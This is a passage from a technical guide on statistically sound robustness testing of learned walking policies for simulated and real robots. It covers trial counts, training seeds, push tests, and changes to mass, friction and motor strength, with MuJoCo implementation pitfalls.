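The formulas assume independent trials, but simulated trials are not automatically independent. If the policy always takes its mean action and Gymnasium adds only tiny noise to the starting state, a push at step 400 may hit the robot at nearly the same point in its stride in all 1,000 episodes. Randomizing the time of the push fixes this. Several pushes in one episode are not separate trials either, because the robot may still be unsteady from the last one. Peng and van de Panne pushed their characters every few seconds during 128 episodes of 20 seconds, so each episode contained around seven pushes, but the sample size is still 128.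 *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, likewise treats each run as one trial, because each job in a run depends on the state the earlier jobs left behind.

### Stopping early

Checking the results after every ten trials and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for these repeated checks, but sequential tests do. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a sequential test for success rates, and Snyder and colleagues extended the approach to any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a course that the robot completes.

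Their test keeps a running measure of evidence, $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with the old policy (score $r_0$) and one with the new (score $r_1$), it becomes

$$X_{\text{new}} = \bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr)\,X_{\text{old}}$$

where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the procedure adjusts using earlier results only. The tester stops and declares the new policy better once $X$ reaches 20. With $\xi$ held at 0.5, a success for the new policy and a failure for the old one multiply $X$ by 1.5, the opposite result halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins in a row are enough to stop. If the new policy is no better, each step leaves $X$ the same or smaller on average, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in twenty, however often the tester looks.

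Graded scores can save a lot of trials. In five simulated robot-arm tasks, with a budget of 2,000 runs, the best test on plain success or failure used 1,280, while Snyder and colleagues' test on partial credit used 598. The two tests measure slightly different things, since a policy can make more progress on average without finishing more often. For walking in simulation, where a thousand episodes take little time, a fixed number of trials is usually simpler. Early stopping is more useful on hardware. Sun and colleagues ran ten trials on each of seven real terrains, and the only failure was on the stepping stones. Even on the other six terrains, ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%.

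### Trials of one policy and independently trained policies

Training uses random initial network weights and random exploration, both set by a number called the seed. Two runs of the same algorithm with different seeds can produce different gaits. Repeating trials measures one policy more precisely but gives no information about what another training run would produce.

Suppose ten policies from the same algorithm, each with 100 trials, have success rates of 100, 99, 97, 96, 94, 93, 90, 88, 71 and 22% (invented numbers). The average is 85%. Treating the 1,000 trials as one sample gives an interval of 83% to 87%, which is much too narrow for the algorithm's success rate. Someone who had trained only the last policy would have reported about 22%, even after running 1,000 trials.

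The standard error of the average, its typical distance from the algorithm's true average, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{w}{mn}}$$

where $m$ is the number of trained policies, $n$ the number of trials for each, $\sigma$ the spread of the true success rates between policies, and $w$ the average of $p(1-p)$ over the policies. In this example $\sigma$ is about 0.235 and $w$ about 0.077.

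| Policies | Trials each | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 24 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 7.9 points |

More trials shrink only the second term under the root. A million trials of one policy would leave the error at about 24 points, while 100 trials spread over ten policies would bring it below 8.

The spread between training runs can matter just as much. Packer and colleagues tested each policy on 1,000 episodes and repeated the whole procedure five times. For PPO with a simple network, trained and tested on the inner parameter ranges, the success rate averaged over six environments was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points between runs. Chance in the test episodes can account for less than one point of that deviation. The rest came from training, which included a new search for good training settings in each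 run.

Many tests still use a single seed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, cites The Colosseum, a benchmark that runs hundreds of test sets with one training seed and one evaluation seed per method. The review's general rule is to count whatever the claim is about. The sample size for a claim about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects tested and, by the same logic, for a claim about unfamiliar terrain it is the number of terrains.

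A company that is going to install one particular frozen policy should judge it by its own trials and can ignore results from other training seeds. But if the company picks the policy with the best test score out of several, it needs to test that policy again in fresh trials. If ten policies each have a true success rate of 90% and each is tested in 100 trials, the best score will be about 94% by luck alone.

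An average can also hide the runs that went wrong. *Physical AI* lists the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, as a summary that outliers do not distort. In the invented example above it is about 93%, because it leaves out the policy that fell in 78% of its trials. For a stress test it is better to print all ten numbers. Another summary is the share of policies that reach a fixed standard. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up robot training, counts each of ten independent training runs as one success or failure and applies the Wilson formula to the count. In the example, seven of the ten policies succeed in at least 90% of their trials, so the Wilson interval for the share of training runs that would reach that standard is 40% to 89%.

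### A test specification for Walker2d

The test specified below checks whether a training method reliably produces a Walker2d policy that withstands pushes. Like Sun and colleagues' protocol, it changes one thing at a time, at fixed levels of difficulty, with other disturbances switched off.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Body and software | Walker2d version 5, default model, 125 control steps per second; record the MuJoCo version |
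| Policies | Ten training runs with seeds 1 to 10; use the final policy of each and drop none |
| Actions | Mean action, no sampling |
| Disturbance | Horizontal force on the torso for 25 control steps (0.2 s), then reset to zero; no sensor noise or other changes |
| Severity | Impulse divided by the robot's total mass: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 m/s |
| Calibration | Run a separate reference policy first; if it still passes half its trials at 1.6 m/s, add a level at 3.2, then freeze the list |
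| Timing and direction | Start at a random step between 375 and 500; 50 pushes forward and 50 backward |
| Success | Until step 1,000, the torso stays between 0.8 and 2.0 m high and within 1 radian of upright, and only the feet touch the floor; the robot also covers at least 2 m in the last 2 seconds |
| Trials | 100 per policy and level, with the same start states, times and directions for every policy; no early stopping |
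| Main result | At 0.4 m/s, the number of policies that succeed in at least 90 of 100 trials, with its Wilson interval |
| Other results | Success rate of every policy at every level, speed and motor effort after the push, first cause of each failure |
| Loophole check | Watch 20 random successes and 20 random failures at 0.4 m/s |

Dividing the push's impulse by the robot's mass gives the change in speed that the push would cause if the robot were floating freely. When that change is 0.4 m/s, the force is about a fifth of the robot's weight. Trials at the zero level show how often the robot fails without a push, and whether the success rule wrongly counts normal walking as failure. Naming one level as the main result matters because six separate comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, could produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time.

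The whole test takes 6,000 episodes, or about 13 hours of simulated time. A policy with a true success rate of 95% will reach the required 90 successes 99% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% will do so less than 1% of the time. A policy with a true rate close to 90% is about as likely to pass as to fail. Ten policies are enough to show that a method works only sometimes, but too few to rank methods with similar pass rates. If nine of ten policies pass with one method and six of ten with another, the intervals for the pass rates are 60–98% and 31–83%, and the tester should train more policies before calling the first method better.

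## Testing with pushes

The Walker2d test above fixes the body part, duration and timing of each push. Published tests vary widely in all three, so a result such as "recovers from 300 newtons" can describe a hard test or an easy one.

### Force, duration and mass

A force $F$ that acts for a time $\Delta t$ delivers an impulse $F\,\Delta t$. Dividing it by the robot's mass $m$ gives the velocity change that set the severity in the Walker2d test:

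$$\Delta v = \frac{F\,\Delta t}{m}$$

*Robust Push Recovery on Bipedal Robots* (2025) describes one push of 130 newtons for 0.5 seconds and another of 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds. The impulses are 65 and 30 newton-seconds, so the weaker force delivers more than twice the impulse.

The same push is a much harder test for a light robot than for a heavy one. *DeepMimic* (Peng et al., 2018) simulated a 45-kilogram humanoid and a 170-kilogram model of the Atlas robot. A force of 240 newtons for 0.2 seconds changes the humanoid's speed by 1.07 metres per second and Atlas's by 0.28.

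The effect of a push also depends on the robot's height. In a simple model of balance, a robot can come to rest by stepping onto a spot called the capture point. A push that changes the robot's velocity by $\Delta v$ moves that spot by $\Delta v\sqrt{h/g}$, where $h$ is the height of the centre of mass and $g$ is gravity. If $\Delta v$ is 1 metre per second, the spot moves 30 centimetres when $h$ is 0.9 metres and 17 centimetres when $h$ is 0.3 metres, so the smaller robot has to step further relative to its size. Dividing $\Delta v$ by $\sqrt{gh}$ accounts for this when comparing robots of different heights.

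Two pushes with the same impulse can differ in difficulty. A policy that acts 50 times a second can respond 25 times during a half-second push, and the robot may take a step before the push ends, whereas a 0.02-second push is over before the next action. A report should therefore state the force, duration and mass, not just the impulse.

### A force or a sudden change of velocity

Many programs add $\Delta v$ to the velocity of the robot's base in a single physics step instead of applying a force, which is easy to program. The joint speeds stay the same, so every part of the robot gains the extra speed at once, including the foot on the ground, and the torso doesn't start to rotate. A shove to the torso usually tips it as well, and the force reaches the feet only through the joints.

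*ADP* (2026) specifies its pushes as velocity changes. At a change of 3.0 metres per second, which the paper converts to 99 newton-seconds, its humanoid succeeded in 91.4% of trials, averaged over four directions. *RecoverFormer* (2026) pushed the torso of a simulated 35-kilogram Unitree G1 humanoid for 0.1 seconds. The robot recovered in every episode at up to 100 newtons and in over 68% of episodes at 250 to 300 newtons. But even a 300-newton push changes the robot's velocity by only 0.86 metres per second. The *ADP* policy may well be more robust, but we can't tell by how much from these figures, because the success criteria also differ. *RecoverFormer* requires the robot to stay within 45 degrees of upright and stand stably again within ten seconds.

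*ADP* also reports that average success stays above 80% up to an impulse of 115.5 newton-seconds, which corresponds to a velocity change of 3.5 metres per second. The tested velocity changes were 0.5 metres per second apart, so the actual limit could be anywhere between 3.5 and 4.0 metres per second.

### Where and how often to push

A push through the centre of mass moves the robot without turning it. A horizontal impulse $J$ applied at a distance $d$ above the centre of mass also adds angular momentum $Jd$, which tips the robot. A push at the shoulders is therefore usually harder to withstand than the same push at the pelvis.

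In *Learning with Muscles*, Wochner, Schumacher and colleagues (2022) applied random forces to the hip, knee and ankle of hopping two-legged figures, with a 5% chance at each time step. The figures had not encountered these forces in training. Those with simulated muscles lost less of their performance than those with ordinary torque motors.

A single push, followed by several seconds without disturbance, shows whether the robot can recover. Repeated pushes also test how fast it returns to its gait. *Duty Factor Predicts Robust Constrained Quadrupedal Locomotion Across Gait Types* (2026) applied random forces of up to 25 newtons, along with random torques, to a simulated four-legged robot crossing a 3-metre beam. Each disturbance lasted 0.1 to 0.4 seconds before a new one replaced it. With the feet 15 centimetres apart, a trot that kept each foot on the ground half the time succeeded in 31.8%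 of trials. Walking gaits that kept each foot down for at least 80% of the stride succeeded in more than 70%.

### DeepMimic's push test

For the push test, Peng and colleagues applied a force to the humanoid's pelvis for 0.2 seconds, halfway through a cycle of the movement it was imitating, and raised it in steps of 10 newtons until the humanoid fell. These are the largest forces it survived:

| Skill | Forward push (N) | Sideways push (N) |
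|---|---|---|
| Walk | 240 | 300 |
| Run | 720 | 300 |
| Backflip | 440 | 100 |
| Cartwheel | 200 | 470 |
| Spinkick | 690 | 600 |

The runner and the walker each have a mass of 45 kilograms. The forward push on the runner is 144 newton-seconds, equivalent to a velocity change of 3.2 metres per second. The forward push on the walker is 48 newton-seconds, equivalent to a change of 1.07 metres per second.

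The training included no pushes. Peng and colleagues suspect that much of the policies' robustness comes from exploration noise. They didn't test this by training with less noise. The PD controllers at the joints may also have helped.

The test covers only one moment in each movement, so the table isn't enough to conclude that running is three times as robust as walking to forward pushes. The push lasts a quarter of the running cycle and a sixth of the walking cycle, and the "halfway" point depends on where someone cut the recording. The body's pose halfway through a backflip has little in common with any pose in a walk. The test also didn't include backward pushes.

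### The same push half a stride later

In *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, Li, Ou and colleagues (2026) show how much the timing of a push can matter. Their controller plans movements with a physics model instead of using a learned policy, but timing affects push tests on any walking robot. They pushed the torso of a simulated G1 for 0.12 seconds, always 15 seconds into a slow walk. Starting at 80 newtons, they raised the force until some part other than a foot touched the ground. The robot withstood 245 newtons forward, 205 backward, 175 to the right and only 80 to the left.

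Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the leftward and rightward figures to the robot standing on its left leg when it was pushed, and write that the leftward push drove the body away from the standing foot. This seems inconsistent with the directions they give, since a leftward push should carry the body over the left foot, and the right leg would then have to cross over to catch it. Either way, the robot is nearly symmetrical, so a push half a stride later should roughly swap the two figures. The safe claim for sideways pushes is 80 newtons, though the abstract gives 175.

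The simulated controller also received the size of the push as an input. A real robot would have to estimate it, so these limits are probably optimistic.

### Maps of direction and force

A recovery map shows how a robot's success in recovering from a push depends on the push's direction and strength. It is usually a circular plot in which the angle is the push's direction and the distance from the centre is its force. Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025), in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, made one for a simulated four-legged robot walking at 0.3 metres per second. They applied pushes of 50 to 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds in random horizontal directions, and varied the starting time by up to a second so that no single posture would bias the result. Training had included pushes of up to 150 newtons.

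A policy with fixed, stiff joints recovered from 81.8% of all pushes below 300 newtons, and one that could adjust the stiffness of each joint recovered from 90.4%. These averages include many easy pushes. If the forces were spread evenly over the range, the success rates between 250 and 300 newtons were about 49% and 78%, a much larger difference.

All the policies in that test were weakest against pushes from the side. In *LocoWM*, however, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet, driving forward at 0.5 metres per second, tolerated larger pushes from the side than from the front or back. The wheels may be one reason for the difference, but the success criterion also differed. A trial in *LocoWM* failed if a loose payload fell off the robot's back, even if the robot stayed upright.

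A map can also be misleading if some directions have too few trials. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports more than 300 pushes on Bolt, a two-legged robot, and shows the largest impulse it survived in each 45-degree sector. One diagonal sector looked stronger than the other three, which the paper attributes to too little data. Reporting a success rate with the number of trials is safer than reporting the largest push survived, because a single lucky recovery can set the maximum.

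### A complete push test

Suppose we want to test a simulated 35-kilogram humanoid that walks at 0.5 metres per second. The policy outputs 50 actions per second, and the simulator takes 200 physics steps per second.

1. Let it walk for five seconds and wait for the next landing of the left foot. Divide the stride from there into four quarters. The left leg carries most of the weight in the first two and the right leg in the other two.
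2. Push the torso for 0.1 seconds in one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart, measured from the robot's current heading. Choose the exact start at random within the quarter.
3. Use forces of 70, 140, 210, 280, 350 and 420 newtons, which correspond to velocity changes of 0.2 to 1.2 metres per second. Run every level even after a failure, because a robot sometimes falls at one force and survives a larger one.
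4. Count a trial as a success if only the feet touch the floor in the next ten seconds and the robot covers at least 2 metres in the last five.
5. Run 25 trials for each combination, plus 100 without a push.

The push tests take 4,800 episodes, or about 21 hours of simulated time. The table below shows invented results. Each entry is the largest velocity change, in metres per second, at which the robot succeeded in at least 23 of 25 trials, having also done so at every smaller level.

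| Push towards | Left leg, early | Left leg, late | Right leg, early | Right leg, late | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Front left | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Back left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Back | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Back right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
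| Front right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A tester who pushed the robot only forward would report that it withstands 350 newtons, but the lowest limit in the table is 70 newtons. The limit also depends on which leg is carrying the robot. For a push to the right, it is 280 newtons on the left leg and 140 on the right. On a circular plot, the last column would form the inner boundary, and the robot recovers from pushes inside it in every quarter of the stride.

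If the gait is symmetrical, the results for left and right should mirror each other. Most of the results in the table do, but late in the right leg's turn the robot withstands a push of 0.2 towards the back right, compared with 0.4 in the mirrored case. The policy may be weaker on one side, or the difference may be chance. A policy with a true success rate of 95% gets fewer than 23 successes in 25 trials about one time in eight. The tester should repeat both cases with a few hundred new trials before drawing a conclusion.

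An entry of 0.4 also means only that the robot passed at 0.4 and failed at 0.6. The robot may have weak spots between the grid points, and a learned adversary can search for them.

### Errors in the push code

A programming mistake can make a push much weaker or stronger than the tester intended.

- The force stays on because the script never resets it, as MuJoCo requires.
- The force disappears too soon. PyBullet, another physics engine, clears it after every physics step. If the script sets the force once per policy action and the engine takes four physics steps per action, the robot receives a quarter of the impulse.
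- The push is shorter than one control step. If the script can change the force only every 0.02 seconds, a push of 0.008 seconds either never happens or lasts two and a half times as long as planned.
- The direction is wrong. MuJoCo's input for forces on a body uses world coordinates, so a "forward" push hits a robot that has turned 90 degrees from the side.
- The script overwrites the velocity when it should add to it. For a robot already walking at 0.5 metres per second, setting the forward velocity to 0.5 does nothing.

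Applying the push with gravity switched off and the robot clear of the floor exposes most of these mistakes. The velocity of the robot's centre of mass should change by $F\,\Delta t/m$. The motors can keep running, because forces inside the robot can't change that velocity.

### Pushing real robots

On hardware, a falling or swinging weight is easier to repeat than a shove by hand. In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dropped a 10-kilogram weight from 1 metre away onto the Booster T1 humanoid while it stepped in place. The impact visibly displaced its torso, but the robot regained a stable gait within a few steps. They also held the robot back with a steady force as it walked, and it continued walking once they let go. They had trained the policy with both sudden velocity changes and forces applied over time.

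A weight that falls 1 metre reaches 4.4 metres per second, so a 10-kilogram weight has a momentum of 44 newton-seconds. The robot receives that much impulse if the weight stops on impact, more if it bounces back and less if it glances off. *Booster Lab* (2026) used a 10-kilogram ball released from 1.3 metres and estimated the impulse at up to about 50 newton-seconds, which agrees with this calculation. Both papers show that the robot can recover from such a hit, but neither gives a success rate or the force that makes the robot fall.

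Sometimes the tester can't measure the force of a push. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) instead measured how steeply the error in the robot's capture point rose when the push arrived. The tests alternated between the old and new planners from one push to the next, and this measure differed by less than 5% between the two sets of pushes. Alternating is a good precaution because a person's pushes can change gradually over an afternoon. The measure is less reliable than a force sensor because the capture-point error also depends on how the controller reacts in the first moments of the push.

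## Testing with changed mass, friction and motor strength

A push lasts a fraction of a second and leaves the robot and floor unchanged, whereas a heavier torso, a slippery floor or a weak knee motor affects every step of the episode. The gait has to work in the new conditions, which is possible only if it normally leaves some grip and torque unused.

### Friction

Friction holds a foot in place only up to a limit. The horizontal force on the foot can't exceed the vertical force multiplied by the friction coefficient $\mu$, and simulators use the same rule for dry friction, as OpenPLX's *Surface Contacts* describes. The foot stays put as long as

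$$\frac{F_{\text{horizontal}}}{F_{\text{vertical}}} \le \mu$$

The forces that satisfy this condition form a cone around the vertical, called the friction cone. If a gait needs a ratio of at most 0.4, lowering $\mu$ from 1.0 to 0.5 has practically no effect, but at 0.3 the foot slips in the part of each step where the ratio peaks. Performance therefore tends to stay flat as $\mu$ decreases and then drop sharply, so the test levels should be close together around the drop.

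A tester can find the required ratio by logging both forces in the nominal environment. The moments just after landing and just before lift-off are best left out, because the vertical force is tiny and a slip does little harm. If the ratio repeatedly reaches the simulation's $\mu$ during the rest of the step, the robot is already slipping on the nominal floor.

The ratio also depends on how far the leg leans. If the force points along the line from the foot to the centre of mass, a ratio of 0.4 corresponds to a lean of 22 degrees, or a foot 12 centimetres ahead of a centre of mass 30 centimetres high. Recovery steps are longer. After a push of 1 metre per second, a robot of this height needs a 17-centimetre step, which requires a ratio of nearly 0.6. The robot could therefore walk on a floor with $\mu = 0.5$ and recover from the push on the normal floor, but fall when pushed on the floor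 with $\mu = 0.5$.

Higher friction can also cause problems. A foot that brushes the ground while swinging forward may slide at a friction of 0.5 but catch at 1.4. A sweep should therefore both raise and lower friction. Eysenbach and colleagues tested Ant in only one direction.

### Added mass

The effect of a payload depends on where it sits. If a hypothetical 15-kilogram four-legged robot carries 5 kilograms in the middle of its torso, every leg supports a third more weight, and the joints need about a third more torque to hold the same posture. The friction coefficient needed to avoid slipping hardly changes, because the horizontal and vertical forces grow by about the same proportion.

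Under PD control, the legs also sag. A joint that has to hold a torque $\tau$ settles $\tau/k_p$ away from its target angle. With $k_p = 20$, increasing the torque from 5 to 6.7 N·m increases the sag from 14 to 19 degrees. Unless the policy adjusts its targets, the robot walks lower and its feet clear the ground by less.

If the same 5 kilograms sit directly above the front feet, the centre of mass moves 5 centimetres forward. The front legs carry 12.5 kilograms instead of 7.5, and the load on the hind legs doesn't change. A robot that passes with a centred payload can fail when the same payload is at the front.

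Mass on a leg also makes the leg harder to swing, and the added inertia grows with the square of the distance from the joint. Two kilograms on the calf, 30 centimetres from the hip, add 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 kg·m² of rotational inertia. If the leg had 0.06 kg·m² before, it now has four times as much, while the robot's total weight has risen by only 13%. With the same PD gains, the leg takes about twice as long to reach its target and overshoots more, so the foot may land late or in the wrong place.

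### Joint damping and weaker motors

Damping produces a torque that opposes movement and grows with speed. An extra 0.5 N·m·s of damping removes 5 N·m of torque from a joint turning at 10 radians per second and almost none from a leg standing still. Under PD control, the extra damping has the same effect as raising $k_d$ by 0.5, so the leg follows its targets more slowly, while too little damping makes the leg overshoot them.

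"Motors at 80% strength" can describe two different tests. One multiplies every torque by 0.8, which weakens small corrections as well as hard pushes. The other caps torque at 80% of its normal maximum, which doesn't affect a gait that never uses more than 70% of that maximum.

MuJoCo can limit the command, the motor's output or the total force that reaches the joint. For a simple torque motor, limiting the command is equivalent to limiting the output. Under PD control the command is a target angle, so the torque limit has to be on the output. The *Domain Randomization* section of the manual for mjlab, a robot-learning library built on MuJoCo, describes separate functions for changing the PD gains and the force limits.

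Real motors can weaken unevenly. While Li, Cheng and colleagues were testing Cassie, a person-sized two-legged robot, for *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots* (2021), a malfunction left two motors in its right leg short of torque. The factory controller and another model-based controller could no longer make the robot walk reliably. The learned policy controlled the damaged robot on its first attempt, without further tuning. A test that weakens all motors equally would not cover this case, so it makes sense to also weaken one joint at a time.

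Cassie's training varied the link masses and joint damping between 0.75 and 1.15 times their normal values, and the friction ratio between 0.5 and 3.0. Li and colleagues credit the varied damping in particular with helping the damaged robot. This is plausible, since extra damping also uses up torque, but they did not test the damaged robot with a policy trained without varied damping. They showed the robot handling an unknown load and changed floors, but did not measure a success rate.

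The Cassie paper also plots normalized return, but to show resistance to pushes, not to changes in mass or friction. An intensity from 0 to 1 set how often a random force hit the pelvis and how long it could last, and each point averages 32 runs. At intensities of 0.8 and 1, a policy trained on a library of gaits kept a clearly higher return than two policies trained on a single gait. None of the three had trained with randomized physics. The intensity scale doesn't specify the force in newtons, so we can't convert it into a velocity change.

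### Sweeping one parameter

A one-parameter sweep varies a single value over a range and keeps everything else nominal. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, a 2021 workshop paper by Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues from Amazon and New York University, reports such sweeps on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They trained SAC policies with ten seeds for each body, then multiplied all the masses or all the friction values by a constant, much as Pinto and colleagues did in their 2017 work on adversarial training. On Hopper, the policies had a high return at nominal friction and lost much of it when the friction was lower.

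They compared these policies with ones trained against a simple adversary, which slightly shifted the state used in training in the direction that lowered the predicted return but never changed the mass or friction. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the adversarially trained policies kept their return over a wider range of masses and frictions. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, they were no more robust than ordinary SAC. The researchers used the same limit on the size of the shift for all five bodies, and write that it is hard to find a limit that suits every task.

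This sweep uses ten training runs per body, so it is better evidence about a training method than most sweeps. However, it measures only return, not falls.

Stanton and colleagues summarise each sweep by the area under its curve. Suppose a policy earns a return of 3,500 at normal friction, 3,300 at three quarters, 900 at half and 200 at one quarter. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 1,513. If the tester adds a frictionless floor where the return is 100, the area rises only to 1,550, but the worst-case return halves. The area is less sensitive than the worst case to nearly impossible conditions at the end of the range. However, a policy can still gain area by running faster on the normal floor, without becoming any steadier.

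Scaling all of a robot's masses is closer to changing its motor strength than to changing gravity. Stronger gravity makes a robot heavier without making it harder to accelerate sideways, whereas extra mass does both. Doubling every mass and rotational inertia doubles the inertial and gravitational terms in the equation of motion. The contact forces can double too, because the friction limit rises with the weight, but the motor torques can't. The robot therefore moves almost as if it had its original mass, motors half as strong and half the joint damping. Sweeping all the masses and sweeping the motor strength are nearly the same test, so passing both is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Adding a payload to one part of the body is a separate test.

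### Why a policy can pass every sweep and fail a combination

Added mass and weaker motors can both use up a robot's spare torque. Suppose the knees of the 15-kilogram robot need 60% of their maximum torque in normal walking, and this need grows in proportion to the robot's weight. The table shows the share of the available torque they would then need.

| Motor strength | No payload | 2.5 kg | 5 kg | 7.5 kg |
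|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 67% | 78% | 89% | 100% |
| 80% | 75% | 88% | 100% | 113% |
| 70% | 86% | 100% | 114% | 129% |

A payload sweep covers the first row and a motor sweep covers the first column. The robot passes every test in both sweeps. But in six of the nine combinations that change both payload and motor strength, the motors either have no torque left for balancing or can't deliver the torque required.

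A two-parameter grid like this one shows where the boundary lies, but the number of conditions grows quickly as parameters are added. With seven levels each, two parameters take 49 conditions and five take 16,807, whereas five separate sweeps take 31. With more than two or three parameters, drawing all the values at random for each episode is more practical, as Packer and colleagues do from their parameter boxes. Random draws rarely reach the corners, however. The chance that five independent, uniformly distributed parameters all fall in their worst quarter is 1 in 1,024.

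It makes sense to sweep each parameter separately first, then run a few thousand random draws and record every value. For each failure, the tester can restore one parameter at a time to its nominal value and rerun the same episode. If restoring either the payload or the motor strength alone prevents the fall, the combination caused it, and the pair is worth testing over a grid of values.

### Payloads and slippery ground on Unitree robots

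Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, tested single and combined changes. They trained policies for three simulated Unitree robots, the four-legged Go1 and Go2 and the humanoid G1, on flat ground without randomized physics. They then used a single severity number $\delta$ to set the mass in kilograms added to the torso or one calf, the height of rough terrain, or the friction, which became $1-\delta$.

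They ran each policy both frozen and with test-time adaptation, in which the policy keeps changing while the robot walks. The adaptation uses the critic, a second network that learns during training to estimate future reward and that engineers often discard afterwards. The robot stores the observations it receives. Every 128 control steps, the program takes a sample of these observations and adjusts the policy slightly to raise the critic's estimates for them, without needing a reward signal. The full method, TEMPO, concentrates on observations with low estimates and favours actions for which the critic's estimates are less certain, to avoid relying on overconfident estimates.

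| Robot and change | Reward, frozen policy | Reward with TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Go2, 4 kg on calf | 15.3 | 17.9 |
| Go2, 5 kg on calf | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Go2, 5 kg on torso | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Go2, 7.5 kg on torso | 12.7 | 17.6 |
| Go2, 7.5 cm rough terrain | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Go2, 5 kg on torso and 6 cm rough terrain | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| Go2, 5 kg on torso and friction 0.10 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Go2, 2 kg on calf and friction 0.10 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
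| Go1, 5 kg on calf | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| Go1, 10 kg on torso | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| G1, 2 kg on torso | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| G1, 5 kg on torso | 10.0 | 18.5 |

The paper labels the slippery floors 0.90 and 0.85. The reward is lower at 0.90, so these must be values of $\delta$, and the friction coefficients are 0.10 and 0.15.

The frozen policy earns a reward of 25.6 in the unmodified simulation. Adding 5 kilograms to Go2's calf lowers the reward by 12.6 points, and adding the same mass to the torso lowers it by 8.1, as we would expect because swinging a heavier leg takes more effort. If a tester requires at least half the normal reward, or 12.8, the policy passes with 5 kilograms on its torso. It should also pass on 6-centimetre rough terrain, because it still earns 14.0 at 7.5 centimetres. With both changes together it earns 7.8 and fails, which separate tests would miss.

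Adaptation recovered much of the loss from payloads, especially on G1, but little when the torso was loaded and the friction was 0.10. At that friction, the force on a foot can't tilt more than about 6 degrees from the vertical under any policy. The results with TEMPO also measure something different from a stress test, because the policy is no longer frozen. Only the first column of rewards matters to someone who plans to install a fixed policy. The averages cover six seeds, but Alfarra and colleagues don't say whether these are six trained policies or six sets of test episodes.

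They also mounted plates of 3 and 2 kilograms on the left calves of a real Go2 and let the policy adapt for four minutes. Over five walking commands, with five three-second trials each, the average score rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. The score is the sum of $\exp(-\lVert v_{\text{command}} - v\rVert^2)$ over 150 control steps. By this formula, a robot that stood still would score about 117 for a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second and would average about 102 over the five commands, which is more than the adapted policy scored. The printed formula may be missing a scaling factor, but if it is correct as printed, the higher score is weak evidence of better walking.

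### Errors in changing the model

Changing a value in the model file does not always change the physics. When two surfaces touch in MuJoCo, the engine uses the larger of their friction values, unless one surface has a higher priority setting. Walker2d's feet have a friction of 1.9, so lowering the floor's value to 0.3 has no effect. Multiplying the values of both surfaces by the same factor, as Stanton and colleagues did, avoids the problem. A model can also define friction for a specific pair of surfaces, which overrides the values of the individual surfaces, according to mjlab. Other engines use different rules. For example, the forum question *setting individual friction coefficient among three models* cites Gazebo's documentation as saying that the simulator uses the smaller value.

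MuJoCo's default settings also replace the round friction cone with a four-sided pyramid. A foot pushed diagonally between the pyramid's main axes slips at about 71% of the stated coefficient. The engine stores the friction it used with every contact, so a tester can print it during a run. A tester can also place a box on a slope. With $\mu = 0.5$, the box should start to slide at about 27 degrees if the slope runs along one of the pyramid's main axes.

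MuJoCo stores a body's mass and rotational inertia separately. If a script doubles only the mass, the inertia is too small for a body that is heavier throughout. A uniform rod would then have 50% too little inertia about its centre and 12.5% too little about one end. Stanton and colleagues describe changing the masses but do not mention the inertias, so their heavier robots may have been too easy to rotate.

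mjlab has a function that changes the mass, centre of mass and inertia together and always produces a physically possible body. Its parameter $\alpha$ multiplies the mass and inertia by $e^{2\alpha}$. A comment in the manual's example describes a range of −0.1 to 0.1 as ±10%, but by that formula the mass changes by −18% to +22%.

MuJoCo also calculates some constants from the masses when it loads a model, including values that the contact solver uses. A script that later changes a mass has to call `mj_setConst` to update them. Newer versions of MuJoCo have a setting that turns off a shortcut in the mass calculation for simple bodies, because the shortcut can cause problems when a script changes the model after loading. If a script multiplies the current value at every reset, the changes compound, so three resets with a factor of 2 make the robot eight times as heavy. mjlab prevents this by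 always starting from the original value.

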